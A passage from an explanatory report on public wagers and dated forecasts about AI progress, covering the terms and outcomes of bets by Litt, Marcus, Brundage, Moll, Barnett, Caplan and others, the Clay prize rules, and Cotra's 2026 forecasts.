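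Other terms also raise doubts. The bet was about papers, but TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that Alpöge posted the proof on his website in a formal programming language instead of writing a traditional paper. Litt would also have needed to compare the computing bill with the $100,000 limit. But the terms covered "the best AI models" without requiring them to be publicly available, so Besiroglu could have relied on an unreleased model.

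Bettors can avoid most of this argument by defining autonomy by the messages a person may send. Alpöge's proof clearly fails a rule that lets the user send only the problem and the word "continue", but it might pass one that allows the sort of advice a supervisor gives a doctoral student. The second rule is vaguer, but a judge with a full log could apply either.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

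Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published a much broader bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from two essays in which Marcus had proposed tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They left out Marcus's tests of physical skill, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because robotics depends on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had followed robotics less closely.

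| Task, shortened | What the judges have to settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | How to test whether a system knows "when to laugh" |
| Answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text | How many mistakes a "reliable" reader may make |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* length and quality | Which errors are "obvious" hallucinations |
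| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games to try, and how many |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom the briefs must persuade |
| Write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert | How long to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Literary merit |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Dramatic merit |
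| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether a very recent discovery has changed its field |
| Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Which proofs to use |

A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement between the bettors, decides the result. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They judge what is technically feasible with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it. This is fair to Brundage, because a task's commercial value has little to do with its difficulty. But unless the judges run the test themselves, they may have to predict what a system would do if somebody spent the money.

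The terms are less exact about the system than about the cost. Ten completely separate programs would not count, since the bet is about general intelligence. Developers may tailor the system somewhat to each task, but the judges must decide how much tailoring is too much. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring because, they reason, people also need to see films and practise before they can write a great screenplay.

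Brundage needs the AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks, so the tasks that rest on taste can decide the bet. If the judges reject the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, Marcus wins, however well the AI does on everything else.

Suppose Brundage is certain to get the other seven tasks. If the judges accept each of the remaining three independently with probability p, he wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. He breaks even at about 91%, which requires p to be about 55%. In practice the three verdicts aren't independent, because a panel that doubts AI can write great novels will probably doubt its screenplays too, so he needs a higher p. This may be one reason Metaculus forecasters gave him only a 17% chance. A reader commenting under the bet thought these three tasks demanded more than AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

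The term "Pulitzer-calibre" leaves each side free to praise or dismiss whatever the AI writes. Requiring the book to win a Pulitzer Prize wouldn't work, because the prize committee may not accept books by AI and many excellent books don't win. A sceptical judge may find a novel hollow because they know a machine wrote it. The panel could reduce this problem by asking former Pulitzer jurors to rank AI books among recent finalists without telling them which are which. The jurors would still be using their taste, but they couldn't adjust it to suit one side. A blind test is harder to arrange for a scientific discovery, since scientists may need years to agree that it has changed their field.

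Marcus and Brundage tightened the mathematical task after publishing it. After Litt objected to how it was set up and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had first framed it, they limited the test to proofs that rely on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or within N pages of further reading. They left the value of N for later. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas. Even a system that translates 95% of such proofs correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and one that manages 99% would have an 82% chance.

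In December 2026 the bet still has almost thirteen months to run. The Riemann proof suggests that the formalisation task is within reach, since Claude produced millions of lines that a computer could check. Translating 20 papers by other people is different, however, because the system has to work out what each author meant. The proof supports Brundage less on the discovery task, which allows "little or no human involvement". Alpöge's guidance probably exceeds that limit, and the judges would also have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery.

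Brundage took the bet as a trackable test of his stated view that AI will probably progress very quickly, though he is not sure this is desirable. Marcus also worries about rapid progress unless work on aligning AI with human values keeps up. They agreed in writing that AI completing eight of the ten tasks, enough for Brundage to win, would be strong evidence of AGI. Marcus proposed the tasks, so he can't easily say afterwards that they were irrelevant.

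### A growth bet with few loopholes

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and four other people agreed on X to bet on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They will use an official statistic to judge the outcome. Moll posted a summary of the terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

The agreement consists of three bets at odds of 4 to 1. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these odds, those betting on fast growth break even on average if its probability is 20%.

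The bettors define growth with a series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the American agency that measures gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. If G(Q) is real GDP per person in quarter Q, the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033,

G(Q) ≥ 1.15 × the highest value of G in any quarter up to Q − 4.

Each part of this definition closes a loophole. "Real" GDP removes inflation by dividing output in current dollars by a price index called the **GDP deflator**. If output in current dollars rose by 20% while prices rose by 10%, real growth would be about 9%, and the fast-growth side would not win.

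The bet compares output per person with its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count as an economic explosion. Suppose that output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6% in a year, but its growth from the old peak is zero. It would have to reach 115 to settle the bet. The comparison benefits Moll's side, and the parties added it on 15 August, the day after he proposed the bet.

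The bet counts only human beings as population, which benefits MacAskill's side. If the government began to count AI systems as people, official GDP per person could fall during a boom. For example, if GDP rose by 50% while the official population doubled, official GDP per person would fall by 25%. Under the bet's terms, GDP per person would rise by 50%, assuming the human population stayed the same.

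The BEA revises its figures, so the parties also had to choose which figure counts. The bet settles as soon as a release shows growth above 15.5%. If the figure lies between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the BEA's third estimate for the quarter, which must be at least 15% to count. If the first release showed 15.8%, the fast-growth side would win at once and keep its money even if the BEA later lowered the figure to 14.8%. If no quarter qualifies, the other side wins when the BEA first publishes its estimate for the end of 2033, probably in early 2034.

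If the BEA abandons the series or the parties disagree, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the parties haven't chosen one yet. There is no escrow, so the winners must trust the losers to pay. The amounts will be adjusted for consumer price inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of Moll's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks.

A larger difficulty is that the winning condition, unlike the bet's title, does not mention AI. A 15% rise from some other cause would count. AI could also become able to do most jobs without producing such a rise by 2033, perhaps because laws or electricity shortages slowed its use. The parties could have required that AI cause the growth, but then the arbiter would have had to settle a question economists might debate for decades. Leaving the cause out made the bet easier to judge but weaker as evidence about what AI can do.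 Litt and Besiroglu instead wrote terms close to the ability they were arguing about and relied on one man to judge it.

### The Clay prize for the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A prize resembles a bet in that its organiser promises money if an event occurs. When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the institute had to consider whether it met the terms of the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

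The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) gives the current rules, which date from September 2018 and set four conditions for a solution. It must answer the question in the official description of the problem and appear in a suitable refereed publication. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. If the institute thinks a solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, before deciding.

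These conditions protect the institute against paying for a false proof. That used to be the main danger, because a long proof by a human could contain an error that took experts years to find. The Lean check largely removes that danger for the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't satisfy the first condition. Alpöge released code, but the two years start only when a suitable outlet publishes a solution. If a journal published one in mid-2027, the institute could not award the prize before mid-2029. However, the rules let the institute relax its publication conditions if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

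General acceptance is harder to interpret. The institute may look at articles, conferences and awards that discuss a solution. Until recently, mathematicians came to accept a proof mostly by understanding it, so there was little need to specify whether the prize required acceptance or understanding. The distinction matters when a computer has checked a proof that no human has fully understood, because mathematicians could accept the proof without understanding it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when it devised the rules, but it stands by their principles, which it describes as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". That wording suggests that a Lean certificate will not be enough without an explanation people can follow.

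The rules also leave open who should receive the money. They allow an award to one person or to several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests they were written with people in mind. They do not forbid using a computer or set a minimum share of the work that a person must do. Alpöge could argue that he used Claude as a tool and guided it to the proof. That guidance would help his claim to the prize, though it would have counted against Besiroglu under the word "autonomously". If Claude had worked entirely alone, Besiroglu would have had the stronger case, but it would be less clear whom the institute could pay.

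Another AI result had already raised the question in September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". The prize rules for this problem accept an answer showing either that the equations can fail in this way or that they never do. According to eNCA (2026), OpenAI said it would not claim the money if the finding was confirmed, which spared the Clay Mathematics Institute one decision about credit. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes its process as "deliberately unhurried".

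The institute alone may interpret or change the rules, its decisions are final, and it need not explain them. Its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years. A bettor would be unwise to give an opponent this much power. The institute's discretion lets it deal with a case that nobody foresaw in 2018, but it also means that Alpöge can't work out from the rules whether he has won. The institute may also include someone else in an award if the solution depends crucially on that person's earlier published work, and it may give no prize at all if it can't settle who deserves the credit.

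## How have public bets on AI turned out?

Seven of the fourteen bets in the table have a clear winner. David Levy won both of his chess bets, the second in 1984. People who bet that AI would succeed won the other five. One bet, from Nintil's *A list of all my bets*, ended without a clear result, and the rest have not reached their deadlines.

| Made | Bet no | Bet yes | Claim | Stakes (no side first) | Deadline | Outcome |
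|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | David Levy | John McCarthy and others | A program will beat Levy in a chess match | £1,250 each side | August 1978 | Levy won |
| About 1979 | David Levy | Dan McCracken | The same | $1,000 | Five years | Levy won |
| 2002 | Mitch Kapor | Ray Kurzweil | A computer will pass a long Turing test | $10,000 each | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| 2017 | Nintil's author | Miles Brundage | A bot will beat StarCraft professionals | $100 | End of 2018 | Unclear |
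| 2017 | Bryan Caplan | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI will end the world | $100 now for $200 later | 1 January 2030 | Not yet due |
| 2021–22 | Paul Christiano | Eliezer Yudkowsky | An AI will win Olympiad gold in mathematics | Credibility | 2025 contest | Yudkowsky won |
| 2022 | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | Tomás B. | AI will reach at least two of seven milestones | $500 each side | 1 January 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
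| 2022 | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | Nathan Helm-Burger | The same | $500 against $1,500 | 1 January 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| 2022 | Vitor | Scott Alexander | An image model will draw three of five scenes | $100 each | 1 June 2025 | Alexander won |
| 2023 | Bryan Caplan | Matthew Barnett | An AI will get A's on five of six economics exams | $500 each | 30 January 2029 | Not yet due |
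| 2024 | Gary Marcus | Miles Brundage | AI will do eight of ten tasks | $2,000 against $20,000 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Daniel Litt | Tamay Besiroglu | AI will write top number theory papers | $750 against $250 | March 2030 | Litt conceded in 2026 |
| 2026 | Bryan Caplan | Greg Colburn | AI will end the world | $250 now for $500 later | 1 January 2030 | Not yet due |
| 2026 | Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | William MacAskill and two others | American output per person will grow 15% in a year | $240,000 against $60,000 | End of 2033 | Not yet due |

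A bet in the "no" column doesn't necessarily mean the bettor thought little of AI. Christiano expected AI to transform the world and doubted only that it would win one particular medal. Barnett and Besiroglu bet against fast progress in 2022, and each later took the other side in a new bet.

### Alexander and Vitor on image generation

In mid-2022 the best image models could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when the lipstick was meant for the fox, they often put it on the astronaut. Researchers call this missing skill **compositionality**, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better models to acquire it within months. A commenter called Vitor thought the problem showed that these systems had no internal model of the world, and offered to bet.

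Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander, would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

Alexander claimed victory after three months. Google had let him run the prompts through Imagen, an unreleased model, and Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* counted three of the five scenes as correct. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. Another Google model, Parti, got two scenes right, and a third in its eleventh picture, which was one over the limit.

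Vitor did not concede, and other readers complained that the pictures were wrong. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, then showed pictures to its graders without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts were. No grader described the bell as being on the llama's tail. One described it around the animal's neck and another saw it hanging from the snout. Hiding the prompts was a good check because people who expect a bell on the tail are more likely to see one. Surge then asked ten graders to judge each picture against its prompt. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat, five accepted the best llama, and none accepted any of the farmers. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

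The table shows how the five scenes fared each time someone graded them.

| Scene | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
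| Digital art: child riding a llama through a desert, bell on its tail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Graders kept disagreeing until the models became clearly good enough. Before Surge's verdict in January 2024, prediction markets had put the chance of success at 62%, and some traders were furious when the verdict was one scene short of a pass. Alexander credited Imagen 3 with three scenes, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* credited it with four, using only four pictures per prompt. By June 2025, GPT-4o had produced all five scenes on its first try, and Gwern had ruled for Alexander, accepting the basketball as red because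 the whole picture had a yellow tint.

In a 2022 comment under a post by Marcus, Vitor wrote that the bet's terms made the task too easy by counting only the best of ten pictures. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right. If that is true of all five scenes, it has a 77% chance of winning the bet, despite getting 90% of its pictures wrong. This objection doesn't affect the result, because GPT-4o succeeded on its first try, but it would have mattered if Alexander had won in 2022.

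Marcus complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had won a bet against an unknown commenter but written as if he had met Marcus's own, harder challenges. He also argued that developers can train models on well-known examples, and these five prompts had been public for three years. Another reader replied that GPT-4o also did well on new variations, such as a horse riding a cowboy. Alexander reported that GPT-4o still failed on a more crowded scene, in which a fox held a basketball and read a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder.

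### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones and offered two bets that AI would reach no more than one of them. One bet ran to the start of 2026 at even odds, and the other ran to the start of 2030 at 3 to 1 in their favour. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet.

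| Milestone | Progress | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, which doesn't show that it passed in all 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, and scores were heading above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of 10^30 operations, or one using $1 billion of rented computing | Hard to judge, because companies rarely publish the cost of a single run | Compute was doubling every six months, a trend that would have reached the mark in time |
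| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a 500-problem version in September 2024 | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Unclear, as developers moved on to newer coding tests | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 | Christiano may have overstated the difficulty |
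| A robot that reliably loads and empties a dishwasher at close to human speed | Not reached by 2025 | Barnett and Besiroglu were probably right |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not reached by 2025 | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The Olympiad gold and the MATH score were enough to decide both bets for the other side before 2026. A strict reader might have rejected o1's score because it covered only part of the benchmark, and the bettors would then have had to argue about MMLU, APPS or the cost of a training run.

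Barnett began to doubt his position within months, when a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH. He then read the problems for the first time. He had relied on descriptions of the benchmark as very hard and on examples picked by bloggers, but many of the problems were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software. The previous record, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was weak evidence of what the best systems could do. After reading the problems, he put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At those probabilities, he expected only to break even on each bet.

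By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had technically lost yet. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. One of the winners accepted the early payment but reserved the right to return it if progress was slower than expected.

In his retrospective, Barnett reviews each milestone and is shocked at how poorly he had reasoned about almost all of them. He had not extended existing trends to the deadline or checked what a passing score required. He is also surprised that so few people bet against him.

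His position was weaker still because AI only had to reach two of the seven milestones. With independent and equally likely milestones, the even bet would have been fair if each had about a 23% chance of happening by 2026. At 30% each, AI would have had a 67% chance of reaching at least two. In reality the milestones are related, because one general advance can bring several within reach. That makes it more likely that AI reaches either many of them or none, which helps the side betting no. Even so, someone could reasonably doubt each milestone and still be wrong to bet that AI would reach fewer than two.

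### Caplan's economics exams

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on AI. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics and graded it 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan says that at least 95% of new technologies fall short of what was promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. One reader answered that a person who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

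Under the terms, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI may take each exam once, and Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam that was flawed or unfairly marked. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. It is unclear from the terms whether Caplan owes him $500 in total if he wins, which would only return his stake, or $500 on top of it.

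Two months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett reports that he had separately run the exam and graded the answers himself at 66, also an A. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years.

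Caplan first suspected contamination, since his blog had published the questions along with model answers. Friends assured him that GPT-4's training data was too old to include them. He then gave it an exam for a course he had never taught before, so there were no earlier exams for GPT-4 to have seen. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, higher than any student. The new exam was much better evidence against contamination than his friends' assurances. The grading was still not blind, because Caplan knew which answers came from the AI. One reader also objected that he had marked GPT-4 down for disagreeing with his politics.

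Caplan called GPT-4 a real exception to his rule about new technologies but did not concede, giving himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate was reasonable, since an AI with an independent 90% chance of an A on each exam would fail to get at least five A's out of six about 11% of the time. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance, according to the page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, which also lists related markets.

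He had little reason to concede early, since he already held Barnett's money and inflation was reducing the value of what he might have to repay. Barnett had been in a similar position in his own 2022 bets and conceded anyway, as did Litt in 2026. How soon a loss is recorded therefore depends partly on the loser's temperament.

### Kapor, Kurzweil and the Turing test

In 2002, Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden people and machines and tries to tell them apart.

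Kapor and Kurzweil chose a demanding version of the Turing test. Three judges each interview a computer and three humans for two hours per candidate, a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Each bettor stakes $10,000, and the money goes to charity.

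To win the bet for Kurzweil, a computer has to pass as human for two hours rather than five minutes, which gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer or teach it something new. The computer also has to hide its strengths, since a candidate that can translate Latin and write code in seconds is obviously not an ordinary person. Companies usually train their assistants to say that they are AI, so somebody would have to prepare a system that pretends to be human and then organise the interviews. Kapor could conceivably win because nobody did this in time, even if a suitable model existed.

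The bet runs until the end of 2029. In early 2025, Manifold traders put the chance that an AI would pass this version of the test by then at 64%.

### The offer Elon Musk did not answer

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus responded with a $100,000 bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's money and other experts brought the total to $500,000. They add that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's.

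Musk would have won if AI could do three of five tasks. One was cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other four involved films, novels, programming and mathematical proofs, and Marcus and Brundage later used versions of them in their own bet.

Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should either take the bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches, but he may have had other reasons for staying silent. Even odds were reasonable given his prediction, but half a million dollars meant almost nothing to one of the richest people in the world, and accepting would have given his critics years of publicity. He may also have disagreed that these five tasks define general intelligence. His silence is some evidence that he didn't want his forecast tied to a precise test, but very weak evidence of how likely he thought it was to come true.

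An offer to bet is stronger evidence of someone's confidence when they expect it to be accepted. If Marcus had thought there was only a 5% chance that Musk would accept his $100,000 offer, his expected loss would have been at most $5,000. His later bet with Brundage is better evidence of how confident he is, even though he can lose only $2,000, because Brundage accepted it and the stakes are agreed.

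People also decline offers because the terms are poor. Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer on a forum full of people who expected AI to advance quickly, and one reader suspected that the others did not believe what they said. Another reader pointed out that Helm-Burger's side had to risk $1,500 to win $500, a return of 33% over almost eight years. An index fund might pay more, and the winnings would be worth little if AI had taken over the world by then. Those stakes also made sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning, so a person who saw a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years could consistently decline.

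Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical of AI, has since offered Alexander a bet that the American economy will stay roughly normal until February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer explaining that he chose measures such as unemployment and wages because terms like "AGI" let people change the criteria later.

### Do sceptics always lose?

Betting against AI can easily seem foolish to someone who reads only about settled bets, partly because those who bet on AI can win sooner. If two people bet on whether AI will do something by a certain year, the person who said yes can win on any day before the deadline, but the person who said no has to wait until it passes.

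Suppose ten pairs of people each bet on whether AI will do a different task within ten years, and AI does five of the tasks, in years 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| At the end of | Yes has won | No has won | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Year 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Year 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Year 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For nine years the people who bet yes seem unbeatable, although both sides forecast equally well. If AI had managed only the tasks from years 2 and 3, the yes bettors would have led 2–0 for seven years and then lost 8–2 to the sceptics.

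In several open bets, one side can't win until the deadline. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll's side can't win before the end of 2033. Caplan describes another such bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000, which he can't collect before 2045.

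The simplest correction is to count only bets whose original deadlines have passed, including any that ended early. This removes Litt's concession and the Helm-Burger bet from the table at the start of this section. It leaves Levy's two wins, three wins for the yes side (the Olympiad, Tomás B. and Alexander) and the unclear StarCraft bet. So early settlement doesn't fully explain the sceptics' recent losses. But three bets are very few, and they aren't independent, because all three depended on how quickly AI improved between 2022 and 2025 and the Olympiad medal was also one of Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones.

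A fixed test date avoids the problem, because both sides learn the result on the same day. Alexander and Vitor had agreed on 1 June 2025, so under a strict reading of their bet, Alexander could not have won in September 2022, whatever images Imagen produced.

### Who bets, and which bets people remember

Most of these bettors write blogs or post on forums where betting is a custom, and they bet with people who read the same sites. Wadhwa and Marcus point out that Musk had already promised self-driving taxis that had not appeared by 2022, but he had no money at stake with either of them. If the most careless optimists don't bet, sceptics miss their easiest wins. Pessimists about AI have also been reluctant to bet. Caplan says that after he made his end-of-the-world bet with Yudkowsky, nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Colburn did nine years later.

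Bettors also prefer tasks that are easy to score. Barnett and Besiroglu chose mainly benchmarks because people who disagreed about how AI would change the economy could still agree on a test score. After the bet, Barnett maintained that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He lost because he was wrong about the benchmarks, but that doesn't settle whether he was wrong about the gap.

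A bet with a clear outcome also makes a better story. Alexander told a large audience about his win, while the StarCraft bet is recorded on a personal list. Such lists are valuable because they include bets that no one would write an article about. In the StarCraft case, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players in 2018, but the bettors had assumed a fair match, and Nintil notes that the program may have won by entering commands faster than people can. Barnett credits Caplan with 24 wins in a row before their exam bet, but those wins covered many subjects and are weak evidence of his judgement of AI.

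### Software, robots and driving

AI had reached the Olympiad and MATH milestones on Barnett and Besiroglu's list by 2025, but not the dishwasher robot or the Tesla record. By the time Barnett wrote his retrospective, he had given up almost all his other positions, but he still defended his doubts about the robot.

Barnett had originally argued that AI could hardly be close to general intelligence if it couldn't wash dishes or drive. The writer whose post provoked the bet disagreed, arguing that an AI could become extremely good at software engineering without understanding the physical world much better, because driving and handling objects require solving separate problems of vision and control. The results up to 2025 fit this view better than Barnett's, though two physical tasks are a small sample.

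The physical milestones also require more evidence. A developer can run a mathematics benchmark in an afternoon and publish the score. For the dishwasher, somebody must publish a video or report that gives the malfunction rate and the time taken, and shows errors in fewer than 1% of trials from natural starting positions. For driving, Tesla must release figures that cover ordinary weather and roads throughout the United States and include mistakes that a human driver prevented. A rival's driverless taxis would not count, and Tesla could meet the standard without publishing the figures needed to prove it.

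## How well have dated forecasts and company targets held up?

Most public statements about what AI will do by a certain date involve no wager. A forecaster publishes a probability, or a chief executive names a month, and no opponent checks the wording for loopholes as one would in a bet. If they are wrong, they risk only their reputations, which they can often protect by arguing about what they meant.

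### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is **calibrated** if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

The **Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how close a set of forecasts came to what happened. If p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is the average of (p − o)². Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

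Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and four happen. Each of those four adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the fifth adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is 0.16.

| Probability given to each event | Score if four happen | Score if all five happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 |

The Brier score also rewards knowing which events will happen. A forecaster who gave 95% to the four events that happened and 5% to the one that didn't would score 0.0025.

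Five forecasts are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated. If each event had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen 33% of the time, and three or fewer would happen 26% of the time.

### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one task by 31 December and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. She expected to be right about four of the five easier tasks and four of the five harder ones. In August she reviewed all ten forecasts in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

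| Area | 80% forecast | In August | 20% forecast | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Not met, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
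| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale | Probably met | Make a much longer or better game, comparable to two that Cotra admires | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The two clear successes came in June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and in July, when several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad. The birthday party is unclear because nobody seems to have published an example. Cotra thinks an AI agent might manage it if someone spent more on the software and computing than a child's party is worth.

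Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which were useful for finding evidence but less reliable as judges. Fable at first concluded that AI had already made the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Fable also concluded that an AI had probably organised a party without anyone documenting it, and Sol disagreed. One of the achievements under review was Fable's own. Cotra sensibly made the final decisions herself, though this meant judging her own forecasts. She had said in January that where a task was too expensive to test, she would rely on friends who understand current AI.

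The wording of one forecast changed between the two posts. The January version on the Effective Altruism Forum required a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 comparable to a top player's. The version she quotes in August required the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier. The change didn't affect the verdict, though it could have if AI agents had played a little better. Even agents with a harness optimised for Slay the Spire had won none of 21 runs at a modest difficulty setting.

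Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. An August review is provisional because AI could still complete the remaining tasks before the deadline.

### What counts as a mathematics paper?

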